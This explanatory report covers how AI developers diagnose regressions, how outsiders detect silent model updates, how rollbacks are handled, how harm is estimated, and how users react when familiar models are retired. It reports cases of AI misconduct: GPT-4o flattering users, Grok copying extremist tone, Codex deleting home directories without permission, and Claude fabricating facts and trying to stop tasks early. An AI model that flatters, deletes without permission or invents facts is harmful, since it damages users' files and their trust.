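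Tibo and the team found no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and accuracy fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more. A bug in the software that constrains the model's output also made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic's users had seen much the same symptom a few weeks earlier because of a misconfigured server, so engineers cannot identify the faulty layer from a symptom alone.

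A year later, quality problems again had several overlapping causes. On 12 September 2026, nine days after the first organisations got GPT-6 Astra, Tibo announced three main repairs, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some "skills", which are reusable instructions, dated from earlier models and were running too often or stopping Astra from checking its work. An experiment in managing long conversations had made the model stop early or answer old messages for roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some misconfigured servers had also measurably lowered the quality of the traffic they handled.

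Problems with skills are hard for a developer to find in advance, because customers write many skills themselves and an evaluation with the standard setup won't include those. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises customers to revise their skills for the new model. A developer could also ask some customers for permission to test their existing instructions before releasing an update.

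### An order for finding the cause

These cases suggest checking the version first, then the route, the settings, the prompt and finally the weights. At each step, engineers repeat a request that went wrong and change only one layer. They should repeat it many times, since a language model can give different answers to the same request.

| Layer | What to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Program builds, model snapshots and active experiments | The reasoning bug in Claude Code |
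| Route | The same request on each group of servers and type of chip | Sonnet 4 requests on the wrong servers |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, memory and length of conversation | The lower default effort |
| Prompt | The instructions with and without each line, including the customer's own | The word limits; old skills in Codex |
| Weights | Old and new weights with everything else identical | The flattering GPT-4o update |

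The easiest checks come first, regardless of how likely each cause is. Engineers can read the version and route from a good log in minutes, while settings and prompts require repeated tests. Weights come last because correcting them may require more training, and because a comparison of two models means little if they ran on different servers or with different instructions. If a fault began with a new model and appears on every server, the first four checks should be quick.

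A repair can work even when the fault is in a different layer. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 by changing the system prompt, although the problem came from training. Engineers also shouldn't stop at the first cause they find, because each of these four investigations at Anthropic and OpenAI found at least three causes. After each repair, they need to check whether the kind of complaint it was meant to fix has stopped, and keep looking if other kinds continue.

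## Changes behind a stable model name and how users detect them

Engineers inside a company can look up the version, server and settings that produced a bad answer. Customers usually see only the model's name, which can stay the same even when much of the system behind it changes. A change that the developer doesn't tell customers about is a silent update. Customers can now detect many silent updates by testing the model from outside, in some cases for less than a dollar a year, but these tests seldom reveal what changed or why.

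### What a fixed name guarantees

OpenAI put the date in the names of its GPT-4o snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and used the shorter name gpt-4o as an alias that could be pointed at a newer snapshot. A company that builds software on an alias gets each improvement automatically, along with any new faults. If it uses a snapshot, it can test the next version before switching.

OpenAI seems to have kept that snapshot stable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored it between June and December 2025 and detected no change in it or in the 18 other OpenAI endpoints they followed (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider).

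However, a version number in a model's name doesn't guarantee that requests will keep going to that version. In January 2026 Together AI, a company that runs other developers' models for customers, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It listed the change in its public changelog, but customers who didn't read that could easily have missed the change.

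Even a snapshot can behave differently after a change to the system prompt, default settings or serving software. A provider may also save money by storing the weights less precisely (quantization), which can make answers worse. Some products use several models under one name. InfoQ reports complaints from Reddit users that Claude Code passes some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model and that they could see this only in detailed logs.

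### OpenAI's safety routing and Anthropic's hidden limits

In early September 2025, OpenAI described a plan to send ChatGPT conversations to a different model in moments of "acute distress". The self-published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* says that on 27 September, users reported that technical data from ChatGPT showed some of their messages going to an unlisted model named "gpt-5-chat-safety".

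OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed the next day that the company was testing a safety router. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, he said that the router chose a model for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The router now covered "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder noted was broader than acute distress.

Many who objected were paying subscribers who had chosen a particular model. They could not turn the routing off, and it was hard to tell when it happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. OpenAI later began adding a "Used GPT-5" note under some rerouted replies, as a user explains in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025).

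Sending someone in distress to a more careful model is easy to defend, and OpenAI had announced the general idea. But naming the model on request helps only people who already suspect a switch. The note under the reply is much better because everyone can see it.

In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 gave weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, and Anthropic deliberately did not tell the users affected. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary. After a day of criticism, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

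### Repeating a fixed set of questions

The simplest way to look for behavioural drift, a change over time in how a service answers the same requests, is to ask the same questions every week and compare the scores. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT this way and found that some scores had fallen sharply. Critics replied that some declines were only changes of format. For example, an automatic test can fail a correct program because the model now puts formatting marks around it. The study also compared versions with different dates, so it did not show that OpenAI had changed a model behind a fixed name.

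A user who repeats a set of questions should keep the full answers and read some of those whose scores changed. Repeated testing can get expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A score reflects little of what is in an answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text itself, using a two-sample test. The user first collects a reference set, such as ten answers to each of 25 prompts, from the same service a month earlier or, if the weights are public, from a copy they run themselves. The user then collects a new set from the service to compare with the reference set.

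For each pair of answers to the same prompt, software counts the positions where the two have the same character or token. It then calculates

gap = average match within the old set + average match within the new set − 2 × average match between the sets

If nothing has changed, an old and a new answer should match about as well as two old answers do, and the gap will be close to zero. To check whether a larger gap could be due to chance, the software mixes the two sets of answers and splits them at random many times. If fewer than 5% of these splits produce a gap as large as the real one, the software reports a change.

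At that 5% false-alarm rate, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting quantization or a watermark (a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The researchers used a stricter 1% false-alarm rate here, so chance would explain less than one of the eleven. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

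One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from Meta's Llama model about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Every Together AI endpoint passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. The size of the gap was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming tasks, so a difference does not necessarily mean a decline.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another test for models with public weights. The user gets one answer from the service and about 100 from a local copy, then calculates how highly the local copy ranks the service's token. If the two models are the same, these ranks should be evenly spread.

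### Token probabilities and near-ties

Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every possible one, and some services return the highest of these. In a method Chauvin and colleagues published in 2025, the user sends the letter "x" ten times, asking for a one-token reply each time, and averages the logarithm of each candidate token's probability. The user repeats this later and measures how far the averages have moved. The method can detect a change as small as one step of further training, but only 23% of the 710 endpoints the researchers tried on OpenRouter returned probabilities.

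In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) did almost as well without the probabilities. They used prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are nearly tied, and set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. At that setting, the model starts its answer to most prompts with the same token every time. When two tokens are nearly tied, though, tiny variations in the servers' arithmetic can change which one the model picks, so both appear over repeated requests. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

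To find these prompts, the user sends many very short ones three times each and keeps any whose first token varies. The researchers found at least one on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The user then sends five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. Using five prompts matters because a single prompt with two equally likely first tokens has a 25% chance of returning the same token all three times. The chance that all five do so is about 1 in 1,000.

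The table compares the methods on models that the researchers altered slightly. The score is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than it rates an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What the service must return | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Answers | 0.88 | $332 |
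| Two-sample test | Answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | Answers | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the 2026 experiment, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so its score is not strictly comparable with the others. In that experiment, a temperature-zero version of the two-sample test scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

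Hourly checks mean 8,760 tests a year, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. The researchers therefore used much stricter rules on real services. In 2025 they monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked some of the providers about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real.

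A 2026 study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight shifts, counting only those that lasted at least four days. One matched Together AI's redirection of the Mistral model.

None of these tests identifies the new model. Fingerprinting is meant to do that by comparing a service's answers with those of known models. One method, which uses handwritten questions and a trained classifier, can show that a provider has substituted a different model. It is designed to ignore small changes, so it would probably miss a minor update. Other clues, such as the token counts that linked Ox Alpha to Z.ai, can help identify a model.

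All of these methods can miss changes that affect only certain requests. Sending the letter "x" would not have triggered ChatGPT's safety router or Fable 5's hidden limits. Tests through Anthropic's API would have missed the faults in Claude Code in spring 2026, because they were in the harness. A company that depends on a model should run a small check every hour and regularly run some of its own tasks through the complete product.

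### The audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

In April 2026 the GitHub user StellarAccident posted a long complaint about Claude Code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a report with the same totals as the complaint, explains that Claude wrote the analysis from the poster's logs. The logs covered 6,852 sessions on four projects between 30 January and 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

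| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |

Claude Code stopped showing its reasoning during March, so the audit estimated the reasoning's length from a code attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where the reasoning was visible, the estimates correlated closely with the actual lengths (0.97). By this estimate, the typical block had already shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

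The changes are large, but the data come from very few people's work. The percentages in the table imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with 15,000 in the second. The work also changed, with one to three sessions running at a time in February and five to ten or more, spread over ten projects, in March. The audit also reports that a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility 173 times after 8 March and never before, but that comparison means little because the script was a response to the problem.

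Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. Cherny confirmed that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort in early March, but disputed the audit's suggestion that hiding the reasoning was connected to the decline. Cherny wrote that hiding it changed only the display and might have led Claude to misread the logs.

Anthropic's postmortem later confirmed that the word limits and the bug that discarded reasoning had also caused complaints. InfoQ considers the symptoms in the audit a close match for the three causes, but the dates don't fit well. Files read per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes. The logs end only a week after the reasoning bug began and two weeks before the word limits came in.

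A change on 9 February fits the dates better. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason. Cherny, again posting as bcherny, read five transcripts from a user who had set the effort to high and wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little reasoning. Claude had invented facts, including a software version, on turns where it had not reasoned. The postmortem doesn't mention this, and Anthropic has not confirmed it as a cause of the decline in the audit.

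Anthropic also did not confirm the audit's suggestion that it rationed reasoning when its servers were busy, and the evidence for that is weak. After 8 March, estimated reasoning was especially short in the early evening on the US west coast, but it was longer during working hours than in off-peak hours overall. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to serve demand.

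### Why a model can seem worse when nothing has changed

A model that succeeds on 70% of someone's tasks will, by chance, succeed on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. If a million people each try ten such tasks in a week, about 150,000 will have a week that bad, and some will complain that the model has changed.

People's tasks change as well. Someone who trusts a programming assistant will give it harder work, and its success rate will fall even if the model hasn't changed. Expectations can also rise, because a mistake that seemed forgivable in a new product is annoying after six months.

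Complaints can spread because people who read that a model has become lazy pay more attention to its short answers and may post their own examples. When the company doesn't respond, speculation grows, as Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre points out in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026).

Measurements can also look more alarming than they are. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites a security firm's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, up from 51% for Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is very little evidence that Claude got worse.

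A user who suspects a decline can rerun tasks from when the product worked well, several times each, and ask a colleague to compare the old and new answers without knowing which are which. This takes an afternoon and removes most of these sources of error. The developer should investigate complaints in the same way before telling users that nothing is wrong. Some Claude Code users felt that Anthropic had at first blamed them for faults that turned out to be real.

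### What a change notice should contain

Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in its changelog and in a message inside Claude Code. Many users still missed it, and one told Cherny that they had lost about a day of work as a result. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the version and date of each update. This format works well for fixes such as one for a crash in a permission dialog, but a change that makes answers worse is easy to overlook in a long list of them.

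Developers and their customers largely agree on what a notice needs. Jethwa wants it to explain what changed, when, who was affected and how the company will prevent a recurrence. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains adds what users should expect and how they can adapt. For the March change, a notice along these lines would have been enough:

> From 4 March, Claude Code uses medium reasoning effort by default instead of high. Answers will usually arrive sooner, but our tests found them slightly less accurate. This affects Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, not the API. You can keep the old setting by typing /effort high.

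When something has gone wrong, the company should send customers a first notice before it knows the cause. Even a short message saying it is investigating saves them from searching for the fault in their own code.

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. An exact description of what triggers a safeguard would help people get around it. Anthropic defended Fable 5's hidden limits partly by saying they avoided helping the people most willing to break its rules. Providers may also want to keep their methods of saving money from competitors. Providers that constantly change their systems, as Nebius AI says it does, would send customers too many notices if they announced every change, so they need to identify the changes that affect answers and announce those.

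Few of these reasons justify hiding that a change has happened. A developer can tell a user that a different model answered, or that a safeguard limited the reply, without revealing what triggered the intervention. This gives attackers some feedback about which requests get through. But if the developer hides its interventions, a customer who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether the model failed or the developer weakened it on purpose.

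## Rolling back and counting the harm done first

Once a developer knows an update is hurting people, it can change the system prompt, switch off a feature, send traffic back to the old version or withdraw the model. These steps limit further harm, but they don't help someone who has already lost files or followed bad advice. They can also hurt people who depend on the version being removed, so developers sometimes hesitate to take them.

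### Four ways to remove a fault

Changing the system prompt is usually the quickest fix, because the developer doesn't have to load different weights onto its servers. OpenAI did this late on Sunday 27 April 2025 to reduce GPT-4o's flattery while it prepared a full rollback. An emergency prompt is also an untested update, so the developer should run its usual evaluations on it as soon as it is live.

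Switching off a feature works when the rest of the product doesn't need the faulty part. On 7 July 2026 Meta launched a tool that let people generate images using public Instagram accounts. Critics, including a Hollywood union, objected that it violated people's privacy (The Straits Times, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, 2026). Meta removed it after three days (PYMNTS, *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash*, 2026). An AI feature in Google Earth lasted one day (Stan, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, 2026).

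Sending traffic back to the old version takes minutes during a canary because nearly all the servers still run it. After a full release, there may be no servers running it. A server can't answer requests while it loads different weights, so a developer that switches too many at once may overload the rest. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and said it was keeping the service stable and trying not to introduce new problems.

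Fixes to software on customers' own computers can take longer to reach everyone. In version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, Anthropic fixed the bug that discarded earlier reasoning, so anyone running an older version had to update to get the fix.

Withdrawing a model is the most disruptive option, because customers have to switch models or stop work. When Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers went without the model for over two weeks. It is much better to stop a faulty model before anyone depends on it, as OpenAI did that September with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

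### What to keep ready, and who decides

A developer should store the old weights, system prompt, settings and harness together, because an old model may behave badly with a new harness. It needs enough servers to run the old version, at least until the soak period ends. It also needs to check that the old version can read conversations and memories saved by the new one. Practising a rollback on a small share of traffic is the best way to test all this.

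The engineer on duty should be able to pause a rollout or switch off a feature without asking anyone, since a needless pause early on usually delays the update by only a few hours. Changing the prompt for everyone or restoring an old version affects more people, so a named manager should decide, with a deputy for nights and weekends. A senior executive should decide whether to withdraw a model that customers rely on. Restarting a rollout should require more agreement than stopping it, because the people who built the update will be keen to continue.

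### Grok in July 2025

A faulty update to Grok, the chatbot on X, did its damage in less than a day. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, its developer, xAI, changed code that supports Grok's public account. Engadget reported that the change accidentally restored discarded instructions affecting how the bot interpreted other people's posts. One of these instructions led Grok to copy the tone of those posts even when they were extremist, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains.

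Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. It also praised Adolf Hitler and repeated conspiracy theories and antisemitic tropes, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

The faulty code ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday. xAI then froze the public account but let people keep using the chatbot privately. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On Saturday xAI apologised and blamed the code, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The two explanations are compatible, because a bot that copies the tone of the posts it reads is easy to provoke.

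xAI removed the old instructions, restructured the system and promised to publish the new system prompt. Restoring an earlier language model would not have helped, since the fault was elsewhere. Freezing the public account was the right first step, but it came late. Praise for Hitler is among the easiest kinds of harmful content for a classifier to recognise, so an automatic rule could have paused the account within minutes of the first such post. xAI instead thanked X users for helping to identify the problem, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

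### How long faults stayed live

The exposure window is the time from when a fault first reaches users until it is removed. The table covers the cases with the best-documented dates, and includes GPT-6.1 Astra for comparison.

| Case | Fault reached users | Main repair or removal | Exposure window | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April | About 5 days | Potentially all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users |
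| Grok's extremist posts | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours | Anyone who saw the posts on X |
| Three faults in Claude's servers | 5 August 2025 | 12 September | 38 days | Some users of several models, including about 30% of Claude Code users |
| Three faults in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 20 April | 41 days, with a 6-day gap | Different groups of users at different times |
| Meta's Instagram image tool | 7 July 2026 | About 10 July | 3 days | People with public Instagram accounts |
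| GPT-6 Astra's problems in Codex | 3 September 2026 at the earliest | 12 September | Up to 9 days | At least 4,000 to 5,000 users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never | Cancelled in late September 2026 | None | No customers |

The harm a fault does depends on how many people it reaches as well as how long it lasts. The first of the Claude server faults lasted a month but initially affected under 1% of requests to one model, while Grok's posts could reach people who had never used the chatbot.

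Most of the longer windows were long because the developer was slow to find the fault or decide what to do, rather than slow to repair it. OpenAI took about three of its five days to conclude that GPT-4o was misbehaving. Anthropic took a month to restore Claude Code's reasoning effort, although it knew from the start what it had changed.

A developer can shorten the time users are exposed to a problem by undoing a suspected change before proving that it is the cause, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4 in 2025. But engineers may then never learn whether they removed the real cause, so they have to keep watching for the same complaints.

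### What a rollback cannot undo

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the model erased some Codex users' home directories, and they could not recover their personal files, according to 24 Канал's *Будьте обережені* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The deletions happened on Mac and Linux computers when Codex had full access. OpenAI advised people to restrict the program's permissions while it prepared a fix. The company confirmed that the model had deleted files without permission but called the rare deletions an honest mistake, according to Jucan's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (2026), a Romanian report.

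OpenAI had some warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted the wrong virtual machines while OpenAI's staff were using it. Switching to a better model would not restore the deleted files. The only reliable protection is to act beforehand, for example by having the agent move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them.

Messages are just as hard to take back. A company can delete a chatbot's public posts, but people may have copied them, and it can't make someone forget an email that an agent sent to the wrong address. If an agent leaks a password, the owner can change it, but there is no similar fix for a leaked medical history. Advice can also have lasting effects. If someone quit a job in April 2025 because GPT-4o praised the idea, OpenAI did not reverse that decision by restoring the old version.

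A fault can also persist in the product after a rollback. The old model may still read flattering replies in an unfinished conversation, or memories the service stored while the faulty version was live. A developer should record which version produced each reply and memory, so that it can remove the affected memories or ask users to review them. Bad code can persist in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that security professionals warned of dangerously degraded code from Claude Code in spring 2026, and any such code may still be running in customers' products.

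Copies of a model that people have downloaded, as with GPT-2, are also beyond the developer's reach.

Developers can compensate users for some losses. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April 2026, after one of its bugs had probably used them up too quickly. The reset restored some of the usage customers had paid for, but it did not make up for the hours they had spent correcting Claude's mistakes.

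### Calculating expected harm

To compare ways of releasing an update, a developer can estimate

expected harm = people exposed × rate × severity

The rate is the share of exposed people whom the fault harms, and severity is the average harm per person harmed. If the fault can occur on any day, the developer can calculate the harm for one day and multiply it by the number of days in the exposure window.

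Suppose 10 million people use a programming agent every day. An update makes it delete the files of one user in 10,000 each day, and each victim loses 20 hours of work. Suppose also that victims complain immediately, and that the developer recognises the fault after 30 complaints and removes it a day later.

| | 1% canary | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed each day | 100,000 | 10 million |
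| Victims each day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Time until 30 complaints | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| Victims during the final day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total victims | 40 | 1,030 |
| Total work lost | 800 hours | 20,600 hours |

The full release harms about 26 times as many people as the canary, rather than 100 times as many, because the developer notices the fault much sooner in a full release. Each release harms 30 people before the developer recognises the fault. Nearly all the benefit of the canary comes from exposing fewer people while the developer removes the fault.

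A canary helps more when complaints arrive late. If people take five days to notice that their files are missing, about 50 people will have lost files in a canary before the first complaint, compared with 5,000 in a full release. But the developer loses much of this protection if it widens the rollout before those five days are over.

Average severity can also mislead. An average loss of 20 hours could mean that everyone loses 20 hours, or that one person in 100 loses a year's work and the rest lose nothing. A developer should count the worst outcomes separately, and should not let a small improvement for millions of people cancel out a death.

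### Documented, alleged and inferred harm

The formula needs numbers that developers rarely publish, so most estimates of the harm from real updates are uncertain. The evidence is strongest when the harm happened in public or the developer confirmed it. For example, Grok's posts were public, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had deleted files, though the reports don't establish how many people lost files.

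One user's complaint is weaker evidence. lasertiger claims in a GitHub post, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, that Codex running GPT-6 Sol caused over $10,000 of damage. That may be true, but nobody has published a check of the logs or the cost.

The same caution applies to lawsuits. A complaint is the plaintiff's account, which the court may accept or reject. Even if a chatbot clearly encouraged someone to do something dangerous, it can be hard to prove that a particular update was responsible. The GPT-4o version before the April 2025 update also flattered people, so an incident during those five days might have happened without the update.

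A third kind of estimate comes from multiplying a rate by the number of users. For example, if OpenAI's later estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning also held in April 2025, about 750,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users showed such signs in a given week. That is a rough estimate of how many people in crisis might have encountered the flattering model, not of how many got a worse answer because of the update or came to harm. To estimate those numbers, OpenAI would have to compare the two versions' replies in those conversations and find out what happened to the people.

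### When people miss the old model

Some users will miss whatever the developer removes, so a count of the harm should include them as well as the people hurt by the fault. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT's menu, and many users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI soon gave GPT-4o back to paying users and made GPT-5 warmer. Altman admitted that the company had handled the launch badly and said it had learned a lesson about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day.

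Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied the reaction to that change and to an earlier one at Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. Some adult users experienced this as a romantic rejection.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the study, which covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The researchers classified each post by tone and main emotion, and looked for mentions of loss and mental health.

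| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The researchers had only what people wrote, so they could not diagnose anyone. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users, so these percentages don't apply to everyone who uses ChatGPT.

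In an earlier working paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts. They found no similar rise in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, which makes it more likely that the change at Replika caused the reaction. Posts that mentioned mental health rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, and judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion. However, posts per day had quadrupled, so part of the shift in tone may have come from unhappy users posting more often.

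Even an improvement can cause some distress. In one of the paper's experiments, 302 users of companion apps imagined different updates and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn their original companion. The average was 13.9 if the companion stayed the same, 21.4 if it understood language better, and 40.0 if it could also fall in love with more people at once.

### Why developers hesitate, and how notice and overlap help

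A developer that removes a flattering model may distress the people who are most attached to it, and some of them may be unwell. After the change at Replika, Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. A developer also risks losing customers, whether it removes a version that people like or keeps a bad one. The number of posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321 after the Replika change, and several Claude Code customers cancelled their subscriptions in 2026 because of its faults.

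A bad update is usually easier to remove after five days than after a year, because fewer people have had time to become attached to it. By August 2025, people had been using GPT-4o for over a year. The attachment can be strong. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) describes a man who spent Valentine's Day photographing the moon through a telescope with his ChatGPT companion, Sol.

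Overlap means keeping the old version available for a time after the new one arrives. When Replika brought back role-play in March 2023, it let people who had joined before February return to their original companions. De Freitas and colleagues tested this idea with 320 users of companion apps, who imagined that an update had made their companion cold. The average mourning score was 50.6 without an option to go back and 39.0 with one. The loss was imagined, but the difference suggests that having the option helps somewhat.

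The option had the opposite effect when the companion hadn't changed. People who learned they could return to the old version reported more mourning (16.2) than those without that option (8.5). The researchers suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. A developer that offers the old version should therefore explain exactly what has changed.

There is less evidence that advance notice helps. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 beforehand, and the share of negative posts rose less than it did after Replika's unannounced change. But this could be because Replika, unlike ChatGPT, is designed for intimate relationships. Notice does give people time to save their conversations or adjust their instructions. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), a study based on interviews, a survey and Reddit discussions, found that people already use instructions to preserve a companion's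 personality when a new model disrupts it.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no companion platform had deliberately designed a way for users' relationships with their chatbots to end. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum, lists proposals from research, including advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode", readable copies of past chats and a review of the psychological effects before any major update.

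Keeping the old model available alongside the new one puts users at greater risk when the old model is less safe. OpenAI kept the more flattering GPT-4o available to paying users until February 2026. Few people still chose it by then, so the overlap may have let many move on at their own pace, but it also left some of the most attached users with that model for another six months. If a model is deleting files or encouraging self-harm, the developer should remove it immediately and explain why the same day. A long overlap is reasonable only when the old version would be acceptable to release today.
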